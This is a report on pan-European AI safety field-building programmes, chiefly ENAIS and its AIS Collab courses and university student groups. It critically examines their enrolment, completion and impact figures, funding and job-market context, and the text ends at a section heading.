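# Pan-European networks and training programmes for new AI safety researchers

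## What are these programmes, and why were they set up outside the main hubs?

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, including loss of control over them. Most of the jobs are in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, with smaller clusters in Oxford and Cambridge. People in the field call these places hubs. Elsewhere in Europe, a loose collection of programmes recruits and trains people for the work. Some are student groups that run a weekly discussion course. ML4Good runs eight-day residential courses, AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into research teams, and a few fellowships prepare people for policy jobs in the EU institutions. The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) tries to keep researchers and organisers in touch with each other. This work is called field-building, which means that the organisers bring people into the field and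 support them, but mostly leave the research to others.

### The work and where the jobs are

Technical researchers test whether an AI model will deceive its users or help somebody build a weapon, study what happens inside the network when it produces an answer, and try training methods that might make it behave more reliably. People in policy draft laws and technical standards, advise ministries, and check whether developers comply.

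80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) gives an idea of the demand for research and policy skills. The charity, which offers career advice and runs a job board, posted an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024. Research was the skill that came up most often, while demand for policy skills rose after mid-2023 and stayed high. Some of that rise may be due to the charity's own choices, since it decides which jobs to list and had moved AI policy to the top of its career rankings at about the same time.

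Nobody seems to have published a sound count of these people by city. *AI safety ecosystem research notes* (2026) comes from a contractor who spent several weeks that spring mapping every AI safety organisation, with its headcount and spending, for MATS, a large research fellowship in Berkeley. The contractor expected MATS to publish the results later in the year. The notes show why such counts are rare. Some people were in the leadership of several organisations, and no organisation included contractors in its headcount. One programme for young researchers put an estimated 10 to 25% of its effort into AI, so the contractor had to decide what share of its staff to count.

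The limited indirect evidence suggests that AI safety talent and jobs are concentrated in a few cities outside mainland Europe. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* lists San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington as the cities with most of the talent, and gives honourable mentions to Boston, Toronto, New York, Singapore and Cambridge. Neither list includes a city in mainland Europe, though both are one writer's impression. A commenter on *Alignment related jobs outside of London SF* found that 61 of the 112 AI safety and policy listings on the 80,000 Hours job board were in San Francisco, 16 were in London, and 35 were elsewhere, including remote jobs. The count is undated, probably a few years old, and covers adverts rather than people.

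AI safety work is concentrated in a few hubs partly because the companies that build the most capable models hire safety staff near their main offices. In August 2026, for example, 80,000 Hours listed 39 safety, policy and security roles at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and filed the company under the US West Coast. Shared offices such as Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London also attract researchers to the hubs. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* points out that it is hard to justify opening such an office in a city where nobody would use it yet, and hard for a community to grow there without one.

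Policy jobs cluster around governments instead. The same 80,000 Hours board lists the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees AI, under Europe. The office probably gives people seeking policy work a more obvious reason to move to Brussels than to any other city on the continent.

A lack of AI skills in Europe does not look like the cause. According to interface's analysis *Talent in, talent out*, Germany is closing in on the UK for frontier AI talent, and for the first time in years more AI workers are moving from the United States to Europe than the other way. *Which European countries are attracting the world's top AI talent?* (Desmarais, 2026), which appears to report on the same analysis, notes that the United States and India still lead. These figures cover AI workers of every kind, and how many of them would consider safety work is unknown, but people with the right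 background do live in Europe.

### The usual route in

A newcomer usually reaches one of these jobs by way of an introductory course, a local group, a bootcamp, a part-time research project and then a full-time fellowship. The order isn't fixed and many people skip steps, but the programmes describe themselves as if people followed roughly this sequence.

The introductory course is a reading group with a syllabus. A facilitator, who need not be an expert, leads a small group in weekly discussions. *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, the front page of the directory AISafety.com, lists the course by BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, as the standard one. Many local groups teach their own version. In *Introductory Courses in AI Safety*, one such group describes eight weeks of two-hour sessions for two to eight people, who do the reading during the meeting so there is no homework.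 CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, provides a free textbook, the AI Safety Atlas, for groups to teach from. CeSIA's certificate requires participants to attend at least 80% of the sessions, read the book, join in the discussions, and submit a final project or something equivalent.

A local group is a student, city or national association, often run only by volunteers. It may teach the course, and it gives people a reason to keep meeting afterwards. An organiser in Zürich argued in *Scaling AI safety in Europe* that people stay engaged with a subject longer when they can discuss it in person with others who speak their language. The organiser also noted that a local group alone may lack the contacts to help a keen member find a job.

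People often complain about this gap after the first course. Kambar, Rafael A and ENAIS (2025) wrote in *Introducing Deep Dive, a 201 AI policy course* that many learners finish an introduction to AI governance without knowing where to go next, because they know the basics but not enough to find their way through international regulation. They offered a second-level course in response. Another option is a bootcamp, a short full-time course that usually houses its participants. ML4Good's bootcamp is for people who want to move faster towards a fellowship, a job or an ambitious project of their own.

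After that the newcomer needs to produce some research. At AI Safety Camp, participants join a project part-time and can keep their studies or their job. A fellowship funds the newcomer to do supervised research or policy work full-time for weeks or months. When all the fellows work in one place, organisers often call it a residency. MATS is the best-known technical fellowship, and the Talos Fellowship prepares people for AI policy work in Brussels.

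The last step, getting a job, is the hardest. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, about four jobs, were suitable for people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. Only 11 adverts stated a minimum amount of experience, with a median of four years. The sample is small, the page has no named author, and it leaves out jobs filled without advertising. Findings from 80,000 Hours in early 2025 were more encouraging, with most listings aimed at people with one to nine years of experience, but they also showed few entry-level posts. By either account, someone who has just finished a discussion course can apply for very few jobs, which is largely why the programmes between the course and a job exist.

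The courses at the start of the route are short, and participants pay little or nothing for them.

| Programme | Step | Length | Format | Cost to participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Collab, winter 2026 | Introductory course | Orientation week plus 4 weeks | Weekly groups of 5–10, through local groups | No fee mentioned |
| AI Safety Collab, as listed by CeSIA | Introductory course | 8 weeks, plus an optional 4-week project | Course based on the AI Safety Atlas | No fee mentioned |
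| AI Safety Hungary, as listed by CeSIA | Introductory course from a national group | 8 weeks, plus an optional 4-week project | Course based on the AI Safety Atlas | No fee mentioned |
| *Better Futures Fellowship* | Discussion course with a project | 9 weeks | Remote groups of 4–8 with a facilitator | Free |
| ML4Good | Bootcamp | 8 days, after 10–20 hours of preparation | Residential and full-time, about 20 people | Free apart from travel, with help in cases of need |

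AI Safety Collab is a shared course that ENAIS runs for local groups, and its length seems to vary between rounds. The same organisers run the Better Futures Fellowship, which covers how to make the long-term future go well, and they ask each fellow to publish something at the end. AI Safety Collab reports a 54% completion rate for its recent cohorts, but doesn't say whether this is a share of everyone accepted or only of those who turned up.

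### Why organise at European level?

*Looking for Spanish AI alignment researchers*, an undated forum post by Antb, describes the problem from a newcomer's side. Antb lived in Spain, specialised in software security and computational neuroscience, and wanted to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Antb had found no academic research on it in Spain and could not easily move to the United States or Britain. Another Spaniard replied with a list of AI safety researchers, starting with Jaime Sevilla, who leads the research group Epoch AI. So there were people to talk to, but Antb hadn't known about them. This is only one case, but it fits what the founders of ENAIS said they saw across the continent.

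When ENAIS launched in spring 2023, its founders said they had started it mainly because Europe's groups lacked contact with each other. They had begun a map of cities showing groups, smaller clusters and individual researchers, and they asked people to join a directory so that members could find collaborators in their own city. ENAIS also offered help with getting funding and with finding an "employer of record", which an independent researcher may need. This is a company that formally employs somebody on another organisation's behalf and handles the payroll.

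The founders' second reason was the EU AI Act, the Union's law on AI. It was still a proposal then, and they hoped a network would help policymakers and technical researchers find each other while the text could still change. The Act is now law, but the argument for some European body has arguably grown stronger, because the EU now has an office that applies the rules and needs people who understand the technology.

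They also mentioned travel. Most EU countries belong to the Schengen area, where travellers cross borders without routine passport checks, so it is easy to hold an event in one country for people from ten others. EU citizens' right to work in other member states comes from separate EU rules on free movement. Britain is outside both arrangements. *Scaling AI safety in Europe* treats London as Europe's only significant hub as of mid-2025, and says that travelling and working there has become much harder for other Europeans. On that view, somebody in Warsaw or Lisbon has to go through British immigration to reach the nearest hub.

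It is still unclear what a European organisation should look like. The Zürich organiser wanted to start with local groups, then build national organisations and finally an international network, because starting a local group takes few resources and shows whether anyone is interested. The organiser thought ENAIS does good work but is much smaller than the network Europe needs, probably because it has too little money and the national organisations beneath it are still too weak.

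### Who pays

Participants pay little, so most of the money comes from philanthropists. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from summer 2026 whose figures are often best guesses, lists Coefficient Giving as by far the largest funder. This foundation, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, roughly 70% of the listed funders' total. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn's money, gave about $35 million. A new training programme is more likely to need the kind of grant that smaller funds make. The Long-Term Future Fund, for instance, gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. All these sums are worldwide, and the bulletin has no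 separate figure for Europe or for training.

Much of this money and many of the people come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership with GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to the movement, and the Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Some individual courses also have ties to EA. *AI Safety Collab Winter 2026*, a notice on an effective altruism opportunities board, mentions backing from Lightspeed Grants, a fast-grant scheme, and lists the course under "Building effective altruism" as well as AI safety.

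*Scaling AI safety in Europe* describes both benefits and drawbacks of AI safety's ties to EA. EA gave the young field conferences, offices and contacts it would otherwise have had to build. But it is awkward to advertise an EA conference to outsiders as an AI safety event, and people who care about other causes can feel crowded out. The Zürich organiser would prefer the two communities to separate a little.

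### Two aims

The programmes aim to supply the field with capable people, wherever those people end up working. Many also want to build local paid posts, organisations and teaching in Europe that continue after a programme ends or its founders leave. ENAIS's *European Network for AI Safety*, the form for joining the network, says that many talented people would love to work on AI safety in Europe but have not found "the right place or the right people". ML4Good's *Autumn '26 Re-application* asks applicants to choose a bootcamp in their own part of the world, partly to cut travel and partly to build regional communities.

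The two aims are compatible while someone takes a course in their home city, but they can conflict when that person looks for work. ML4Good advertises alumni at six organisations, three in Brussels or Paris (the European Commission, CeSIA and SaferAI) and three in London or Berkeley (the UK's AI Safety Institute, MATS and the Center for Human-Compatible AI). An alumnus who moves from Lyon to Berkeley is a success under the first aim but a loss under the second, because Lyon loses the person most likely to run next year's course.

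People in the field disagree about how much that loss matters. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* argues for spreading the field out, because mid-career people often cannot move and because researchers concentrated in two or three cities may start to think alike. It also concedes that researchers may gain so much from being close together that drawing them away from the Bay Area, Washington or London would do net harm.

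## What does the European Network for AI Safety do?

The founders of ENAIS wanted it to be the first place people outside the hubs would look for colleagues, events and advice. It has done some of that, but it now mainly runs courses, above all AI Safety Collab (AIS Collab). Most of the public evidence about the network also concerns those courses, and it supports smaller claims than ENAIS has made in its announcements.

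### From the launch to a small staff

ENAIS held an hour-long launch event on 5 April 2023 and credited nine people with the effort, including Gergő Gáspár, who later became its executive director. Its coordination board consisted of volunteers, who expected paid staff to take over once there was money. They warned people hoping for the paid roles not to quit their current jobs yet, and left most of the long-term strategy to the future directors.

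ENAIS promised a lot for a volunteer effort. Besides the directory, the map of cities, the help for independent researchers and the contact with policymakers, it offered to help new groups start, support coworking spaces, and let members hold events under its name. Its possible later projects included regranting, in which an organisation passes on a larger funder's money in smaller grants.

ENAIS's later services were more modest. In late 2024 Gáspár, who posts as gergo, invited European organisers to 25-minute coordination calls, usually held on the last Tuesday of each month. By then ENAIS had started a newsletter for field-builders and was still asking people to add themselves to the directory. In early 2025 it drew attention to the many retreats and conferences planned between March and July.

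All this costs little and is probably useful to an organiser working alone. But ENAIS does not seem to have published the size of its directory or how many people have found a collaborator or a job through it, so it is hard to tell whether someone like Antb, who knew of no other alignment researchers in Spain, would find them sooner today.

There is more evidence that ENAIS has kept its promise to help new groups. By October 2025 it said it had "helped seed" two, AI Safety Dublin and the Dutch Network for AI Safety. In the Netherlands, it had joined several people in looking for a founding director. It is unclear how much ENAIS contributed to the two groups, since "helped seed" could mean anything from a few calls to months of work.

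There is little public evidence that ENAIS has helped people find jobs or funding, or that it has met with policymakers. It did appoint a policy lead, Kambar, and the clearest result of the appointment is the Deep Dive course.

### Deep Dive

Kambar wrote this second-level policy course with Rafael A, a Talos Fellow. Kambar and colleagues first considered using a draft curriculum from the organisation Legal Priorities unchanged. They decided against it because it would mostly benefit lawyers in the United States, and they wanted a global course with more on governance.

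The course has eight core weekly sessions, each with two to four hours of reading beforehand. Participants start with the main themes of AI governance and the technical problem of keeping AI systems under control. They go on to disinformation, political institutions and warfare, then compare how different countries regulate AI, and finish with international coordination. A cohort can add sessions on law, economics and the arguments against regulation. Participants then spend about three weeks on a capstone project, typically a policy paper. None of the session titles mentions the EU, even though the founders cited the AI Act as a reason for having a European network.

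ENAIS and AI Safety Hungary opened the course to the public after one pilot cohort. *Applications Now Open for Deep Dive* (Kambar and Rafael A, 2025) reports more than 80 expressions of interest from prospective participants and over a dozen applications from would-be facilitators, and cites them as proof of a real need for an intermediate course. These figures suggest demand, but filling in an interest form takes much less effort than nine weeks of reading. ENAIS does not appear to have published how many people enrolled, how many finished, or what became of the papers.

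### How AIS Collab works

Running a course takes a lot of administration, which a small group normally has to do alone. gergo (2025), in *Your group needs all the help it can get*, proposed moving some of this work to a central team so that organisers would have more time for their own learning and for ambitious local projects. He was fairly confident that some version of the idea would help, but admitted that he did not work in any of the teams that support city and university groups.

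In *Why not just send people to Bluedot*, Gáspár (gergo, 2025) admired the work of BlueDot Impact, which runs the standard course, but thought it a poor reason to discourage local groups from teaching the course too. Local courses, he argued, introduce more people to the subject, give organisers skills and experience that help their careers, and leave room to try new ways of teaching.

AIS Collab tries to keep those benefits while sharing the administration. The spring 2025 round, as AI Safety Collab described it to prospective organisers, worked like this:

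1. The organiser of a local group signed up with a short form and joined a call with the organisers of the other groups.
2. The organiser copied a ready-made application form and advertised the course locally, using templates for the publicity. A marketing service called Amplify could run online adverts for free, though the group usually had to pay for the advertising space.
3. Each group supplied facilitators, ideally enough for all of its own participants. AIS Collab pooled the facilitators, so a group that was short of them could still take part.
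4. Participants chose a technical track, taught from CeSIA's AI Safety Atlas, or a policy track, taught from BlueDot's materials. They met for eight weeks and could then spend four more on a project.
5. When the course ended, the organiser had a one-to-one conversation with each of the keenest participants.

The one-to-one conversations should turn a course into a lasting local group, since the organiser can use them to find people who will stay involved. The earlier plan in *AI Safety Collab 2025* (Evander H. and gergo, 2025) was for peers to lead the discussions, online or in person. It also listed a third possible curriculum, from the Center for AI Safety in the United States.

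Over the following year the central team took on more of the work and the course became shorter. In the summer 2025 round, which ran from 4 August to 27 October, ENAIS kept the eight weeks and the optional project but no longer required groups to supply facilitators. The winter 2026 round ran from 26 January to 1 March, with one orientation week and four weeks of discussion. It had a single curriculum, the Atlas Fundamentals, and AI Safety Collab mentioned no project phase. The central team handled applications, scheduling and infrastructure, and trained the unpaid facilitators. Local organisers advertised the course, suggested facilitators and could hold meetups. AI Safety Collab expected local organisers to spend two to ten hours a week on this during recruitment and at most three afterwards.

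ENAIS gave no reason for the shorter format when it announced the round. Attendance may have played a part, because in earlier rounds fewer than half of the active participants were still coming by the last weeks. A five-week course is also easier to fit around exams or a job, but participants get half as many discussions. Gáspár had argued for local courses partly because organisers learn from running them, and they learn less the more the central team does.

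### Who starts and who finishes

The best data come from AIS Collab Germany, the course that the international programme seems to have grown out of. Its unfinished public report covers two completed rounds and the start of a third. The percentages in the table are calculated from the report's counts.

| Round | Applicants | Accepted | Active | Completed | Completed, as share of applicants | Completed, as share of active |
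|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023 | 118 | Over 95% | 63 | 30 | 25% | 48% |
| Summer 2024 | 83 | 82 | 60 | 38 | 46% | 63% |
| Spring 2025 | 372 | 312 | 236 | No figure | – | – |

The completion rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated from everyone who applied or only from those who attended. In winter 2023, 55 of the 118 applicants never attended a session, so the rate was 48% among attendees but only 25% among applicants. The gap was smaller in summer 2024, at 63% and 46%. The rate among attendees is more useful to an organiser who wants to know how well the sessions hold people's interest, while the rate among applicants is more useful to a funder who wants to know what happens to a typical applicant.

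Throughout 2025, AIS Collab advertised a completion rate of 63%, which matches the share of active participants who finished in summer 2024. Evander H. and gergo attributed the figure to "recent cohorts", but the share was clearly lower in the winter 2023 round. Across both rounds, 55% of active participants finished.

It is also unclear what participants had to do to complete the course. AIS Collab Germany counted "successful" completions without giving a threshold. In the summer 2024 round, 38 people completed the course, but only about 48% of the active participants, or about 29 people, attended at the end, so at least some finished without attending the last session. AI Safety Atlas' *AI Safety Courses* leaves the details of the certificate's 80% attendance rule to each course, so AIS Collab may have applied a looser version.

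The 123 active participants in the winter 2023 and summer 2024 rounds submitted at most six projects, with fewer than five in the first round and two in the second. AIS Collab Germany recommended making final projects compulsory, perhaps with a small prize, along with exercises and stricter rules for certificates. In winter 2026, ENAIS instead shortened the course and left out the project phase.

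On the other hand, the course takes little work to run. AIS Collab Germany estimated that organising it took roughly nine to ten hours per successful participant, which it considered similar to other introductory programmes. Participants prepared for a little over two hours a week, about what the organisers had told them to expect.

In December 2025 AI Safety Collab replaced the 63% completion rate with 54%, without saying which group of participants the new percentage was based on. The announcement came out before the shorter course began, so the figure must describe earlier rounds and is not evidence about the new format. If, for example, 54% of the 236 active participants finished the spring 2025 round, that would be about 127 people. If the base were the 312 people accepted, it would be about 168. A somewhat lower rate would not be surprising after such fast growth, and even 127 completions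 would be more than three times as many as in summer 2024. ENAIS does not seem to have published cohort figures for summer 2025 or winter 2026.

AIS Collab Germany's activity rates for summer 2024 and spring 2025 are not directly comparable, because it changed what it counted as "active". It reported that the share of accepted people who became active rose from 73% to 76%. In the first two rounds, an active participant had attended at least one session, whereas in spring 2025 the organisers counted everyone they had assigned to a group, including people who never appeared. Since the reported rise was only three percentage points, the share under the old definition may well have fallen. The organisers also described the intake as roughly five times that of summer 2024, though by their own counts applications grew about 4.5 times and active participants just under four times.

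The round was also much less European than the network's name suggests. AI Safety Atlas describes it as a record cohort, with participants in more than 30 countries. In the organisers' breakdown of 234 people, the largest numbers were in London (32), Paris (15), Berlin (12), Moscow (10) and Bengaluru (9). Budapest and Amsterdam had five each and Oslo four. The groups that have taken part in AIS Collab include AI Safety Hungary and EA Norway, but also Safe AI London and a Russian-speaking group called Paperclip Minimizers. An online course has little reason to turn away good applicants from outside continental Europe, but this means the figure of 236 can't be used as a count of the people ENAIS has trained on the continent.

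In 2025 AIS Collab advertised an average satisfaction score of 8.9 out of 10, but this figure is hard to trace. In the two German surveys, participants scored their willingness to recommend the course at about 7.8 and 7, and the only score close to 8.9 was for the feeling of community. The advertised figure may come from a different survey, but if it comes from these two, it measures the feeling of community rather than satisfaction with the course.

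### The survey behind the 25–50% claim

According to AIS Collab Germany, about 25 to 50% of participants would not have engaged with AI safety without the course. If this were right, a cheap volunteer course would be bringing in many people whom no other programme would have reached.

The two ends of the range are results from separate surveys, not a margin of error. About 18 of the 63 active participants answered the winter 2023 survey, and half of them, roughly nine people, said they would not otherwise have engaged. About 8 of the 60 answered in summer 2024, and a quarter of them, roughly two people, said the same.

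Even if those who answered were a random sample, there were too few of them to give precise estimates. A 95% confidence interval, which shows how far chance alone could have shifted a result, runs from about 26 to 74% for nine out of 18 and from about 3 to 65% for two out of eight. The drop from 50% to 25% between the rounds is therefore almost no evidence of a real change.

The people who answered were almost certainly not a random sample, though, because the organisers sent the main survey at the end of the course, when many participants had already stopped coming. If we assume nothing about the people who did not answer, the true share for winter 2023 could be anywhere from 14%, if all of them would have found AI safety anyway, to 86%, if none would. For summer 2024 the range is 3% to 90%. People who stayed to the end may value the course more than those who left, which would push the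 survey result up. But they may also have been keener already and would have found another course, which would push it down.

People are also not very good at judging what they would have done otherwise. Somebody who had never heard of BlueDot when they applied might have come across it a month later. Engaging with AI safety also requires little, and reading a few articles might count. Around a quarter of respondents in each survey planned to pursue AI safety in their careers, which was about four or five people in the first survey and two in the second. They reported these plans at the end of a course, and AIS Collab Germany's list of improvements included a follow-up survey three months later.

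AIS Collab Germany reported the response rates and called its results "indicative rather than definitive", but its opening summary gives the 25–50% as a key result without either caveat. A few participants thought the course had brought them into the field, so the effect is probably not zero, though the surveys cannot show whether this was true of a tenth of participants or half.

### Thousands of participants

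When ENAIS advertised for a part-time executive director in October 2025, it said that AIS Collab had "already reached thousands of participants". The three documented rounds had 573 applicants and 359 active participants in total. The summer 2025 round was still running, and it would have needed more than 1,600 active participants, about seven times as many as the spring round, to bring the total to 2,000.

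Other counts are also well short of thousands. AI Safety Atlas' *Impact* reports that AIS Collab had more than 300 students in the second quarter of 2025, "scaling to 1000+". The first figure probably refers to the 312 people accepted, since the organisers assigned only 236 to groups. The 1,000 seems to have been a hope for later rounds.

The job advert probably used "participants" loosely to mean applicants, who do number in the thousands. The track record published with the *Better Futures Fellowship* lists 2,361 applicants, more than 1,000 participants and 173 trained facilitators over 11 iterations of "various AI safety courses". Even this reading is a little generous, because the fellowship dates from summer 2026 and its totals presumably include the winter 2026 round, which had not yet happened when ENAIS published the advert.

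A total of just over 1,000 participants is plausible, but outsiders can check only about a third of it. ENAIS has announced or documented five of the 11 iterations, all of them rounds of AIS Collab, from winter 2023 to winter 2026. The other six could be Deep Dive cohorts, separate tracks that the organisers counted individually, or courses they ran under another name. A list of all 11, with the number of people who started and finished each, would resolve most of the uncertainty.

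### The programme in autumn 2026

ENAIS is currently running a pilot course called the Better Futures Fellowship, which AIS Collab is delivering from 31 August to 1 November 2026. It draws on research by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleagues at the Forethought Institute into how good the long-term future will be if humanity survives. According to the published schedule, the fellows finished five weeks of discussion at the start of October and have just begun four weeks of project work.

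The discussions take about five hours a week, roughly the most that the meetings and reading for the old introductory course would have taken. The projects take up to ten hours a week. In one exercise, fellows work out how a small group might use AI to seize power, then look for ways to prevent it. AIS Collab (2026) built regular checks into the project phase, with a proposal workshop, a halfway review, feedback from other fellows and a final showcase. Every fellow has to publish something, which suggests the organisers took the shortage of projects in the early rounds seriously.

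ENAIS's *Applications Open* (2026) states that the programme is not an introductory AI safety course and that applicants need a relevant background. AIS Collab mainly wants people who know the principles of effective altruism, already work in AI safety or are considering it, and would be willing to switch to better futures because fewer people work on it. People who have finished a BlueDot course are a secondary audience. Some of the topics, such as the concentration of power through AI, overlap with AI safety, but a fellow who switches as the organisers hope might leave the field that ENAIS set out to build.

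The fellowship is also fully remote, so its main connection to Europe is the organisation running it, although ENAIS is still inviting local organisers to express interest.

It is unclear whether the older services continue. Gáspár posted dates for the monthly calls only up to February 2025, and there seems to be no public announcement of a Deep Dive cohort after the one that began in July 2025. AI Safety Atlas still lists an eight-week AIS Collab course as active, but the entry is undated and probably predates the switch to the shorter format. The latest introductory round with public dates ended on 1 March 2026.

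## What do student groups at continental universities do?

A typical student group runs an introductory course on AI safety once or twice a year. Between courses it holds talks, discussion evenings and the occasional hackathon, a weekend contest in which teams build something. Some groups also help members find a research supervisor. The organisers are students, from bachelor's to doctoral level, and most seem to work unpaid.

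### A year in Groningen

The AI Safety Initiative Groningen (AISIG), in the Netherlands, has documented its programme better than most. In his CV, Joris Postmus dates its founding to November 2022 and mentions a team of more than ten students. Six of the 16 people introduced on AISIG's *About us* page were studying law, which may be why the group gives governance as much attention as technical work.

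In autumn 2024 AISIG recruited students of any level for three groups, according to its *Research & Discussion Groups*. One group worked on interpretability, which means finding out what the parts of a neural network do. Another discussed governance and privacy, and the third asked what neuroscience could contribute to alignment. They met every two weeks for about two hours in cafés and offices around the city, with at least one expert or experienced student to guide them. AISIG hoped they would produce anything from blog posts to publications.

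AISIG's *Get Involved* also lists a late November hackathon on altering the inner workings of AI models and a December pub quiz with a student association called Cover. The main course was in the second semester. According to AISIG's *Courses*, selected applicants joined a technical or a governance group. They read for two to four hours a week, met for another two, and finished with a project. Some facilitators were bachelor's students.

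AISIG taught more than 40 students in its first two years but doesn't say how many finished or what they did next. One of its doctoral students also supervised two members' research on how certain language models retrieve information.

A student who wants to continue after the course can apply to a bootcamp or a remote research programme. In SPAR, a remote programme run by the American nonprofit Kairos, newcomers work part-time with a researcher, so a student in Groningen can take part without moving. Kairos reported 309 participants in 55 countries in autumn 2025.

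### How groups start and stop

Two other Dutch groups began within a year of AISIG. The Delft AI Safety Initiative was about four months old in spring 2023, when its organiser Jan Wehner described it in *Humans of TU Delft*, a column in the university newspaper Delta. Three master's students and two bachelor's students ran the group, which had 20 to 30 active people. It held weekly sessions on a chosen topic and was running its introductory course for the second time. It had also held two hackathons, one on ways to test whether an AI system is safe to release.

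Doctoral students started AI Safety Amsterdam in September 2023. Within a year it grew from a handful of researchers to 60 students and doctoral students (Stoop, 2024, *Initiative for safe Artificial Intelligence at UvA marks 1 year anniversary*). Co-founder Leonard Bereska had expected researchers to join and was surprised by how many students did. The group now teaches technical and governance courses from BlueDot's curriculum, and a small team of master's students does supervised research on interpretability. One of its advisers used to help coordinate the Delft group.

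The sizes are the organisers' estimates, and neither group explained who counts as a member. Most groups outside the Netherlands have no estimate at all. AI Safety Gothenburg, a student group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, taught a 12-week course and later an eight-week one. AI Safety Atlas credits the eight-week course with helping to test its teaching materials before they had their present name. In Lausanne, students from two universities run a working group under the local EA association. Neither the Gothenburg group nor the Lausanne group seems to have published its founding date, size or budget.

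Some groups become inactive, including AI Safety Würzburg in Germany, according to AISafety.com's directory. There is no public explanation. The group described its aims in almost the same words as AI Safety Aachen, which the directory rates as very active, so a group's stated aims are a poor guide to whether it still meets. The directory says the group in Uppsala, Sweden, became inactive because its original organiser ran out of time. Small groups can also become inactive when members graduate.

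The Eindhoven AI Safety Team's page on the Effective Altruism Forum shows no upcoming events, but the directory still rates the team as active, so an empty calendar is weak evidence that a group has stopped working. Eindhoven has taught the technical course in person and, sensibly, since both groups are small, left the governance course to an EA group in nearby Tilburg.

### Standing at the university

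Few groups seem to have formal standing at their universities. AISIG tells applicants that its courses have no affiliation with the University of Groningen, and the Aachen group calls itself an independent student initiative. AISIG values this independence and has chosen not to have an advisory body. The drawback is that students get a certificate but no credits, so the courses compete with subjects that count towards their degree.

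A group can try to get AI safety into the university's teaching instead. Bereska approached lecturers in Amsterdam personally and found them surprisingly open to including it in existing courses. Stoop doesn't report how many courses changed or how much time they spent on the subject. Bereska was well placed to ask, since *academic*, a page on his website, lists his teaching on several master's courses. Lecturers might be less open to the idea if a bachelor's student suggested it.

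Several universities now teach the subject for themselves:

- In Tübingen, three researchers offered a lecture course with exercises in summer 2026, as described in the University of Tübingen's *AI Safety*. It was worth six European credits, a tenth of a full year's study.
- In Aachen, students on RWTH Aachen's *Safety in AI Seminar, Winter Term 2025/2026* investigated recent papers in groups under Professor Holger Hoos, then presented and wrote up their findings.
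- In Paris, two of the écoles normales supérieures, France's elite research schools, have included an AI safety course in a joint master's programme at least twice. AI Safety Atlas describes the later version as seven two-hour sessions and a project.
- Professor Joschka Boedecker co-organises the University of Freiburg's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, whose title is nearly the same as that of Groningen's volunteer course.

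There is little sign that student groups led to these courses, and the directory lists no group in Freiburg. The courses can reach students who would not join a club, but they often define the subject more broadly. The seminar in CISPA's *AI Safety*, taught in Saarland, covers topics from biased algorithms to the long-term problems of autonomous agents.

University researchers can also run open discussions like those students organise elsewhere. At the University of Southern Denmark, the AI Safety & Interpretability Lab's *AI Safety Readings* invites people of any background to discuss recent papers. A lab's staff can supervise research too, whereas a student group has to find supervisors first. AI Safety Amsterdam's *Research Hub* tries to find them by matching students with doctoral students, professors and industry researchers, and it offers to handle the coordination for anyone willing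 to supervise.

### Who pays

Most groups need money mainly for food, rooms and publicity. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave AISIG a grant of undisclosed size that it could spend on reading groups, career workshops, retreats and talks. AISIG had to send a report of at least two paragraphs within 30 days of the grant's end.

AISIG called this the only requirement, but *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, a guide from early 2025, warns organisers that groups with Open Philanthropy money may not lobby or engage in politics. AISIG and the guide may be describing different grants. AISIG also published a long account of Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies, including Dustin Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic. It concluded that it could accept the money because the grant left it free to set its own priorities.

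In July 2025 Open Philanthropy handed this funding over to Kairos, which expected the total to stay about the same. A new group accepted onto the Pathfinder Fellowship, Kairos's programme for organisers, starts with $500 and then gets longer-term funding based on a budget its organisers draft with a mentor. If a group has no legal entity, an American charity holds the money and gives the organisers a card with a spending limit. Only some graduate students can get a stipend for their time. Everyone else volunteers, and Pathfinder offers them mentoring, workshops and a library of advice.

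### How many groups are there?

The best available source is AISafety.com's directory *In-person AI safety communities* (2026), last updated on 30 March. A copy from about a month later lists 20 university groups in continental Europe. Two of these, Würzburg and Uppsala, are inactive, which leaves 18.

| Country | University groups rated active or very active |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | Amsterdam, Delft, Eindhoven, Groningen, Nijmegen, Rotterdam, Tilburg, Utrecht |
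| Germany | Aachen, Saarland, Tübingen |
| Switzerland | Lausanne, Zürich |
| France | Sorbonne (Paris) |
| Italy | Trieste |
| Norway | Bergen |
| Spain | Barcelona |
| Sweden | Gothenburg |

The Netherlands has eight of the 18 groups, perhaps because Dutch universities teach much in English and are close together. The count includes Rotterdam, where AI safety is only part of the group's work, but leaves out Maastricht, a semi-active local group that doesn't mention a university. In central and eastern Europe, *In-person AI safety communities* lists national groups in Hungary, Poland, Bulgaria and Croatia, but none at a particular university.

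The list is incomplete. It omits the University of Turin, although Pathfinder quotes an organiser there. A few years ago, a commenter on the post *AISafety.community* knew of about 40 university groups worldwide and noted that most had no public online presence. Bryce Robertson of AISafety.com has described a plan to check the whole list every three months, but a check can easily miss a group that only has a WhatsApp chat. The continent probably has between 20 and 30 active groups, though the upper end is a guess.

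For comparison, the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a 2026 project that looks for students willing to found AI safety groups, counts such groups at 37 of the top 100 US universities. It began with only American universities but has said it is moving towards working globally.

### What organisers say works

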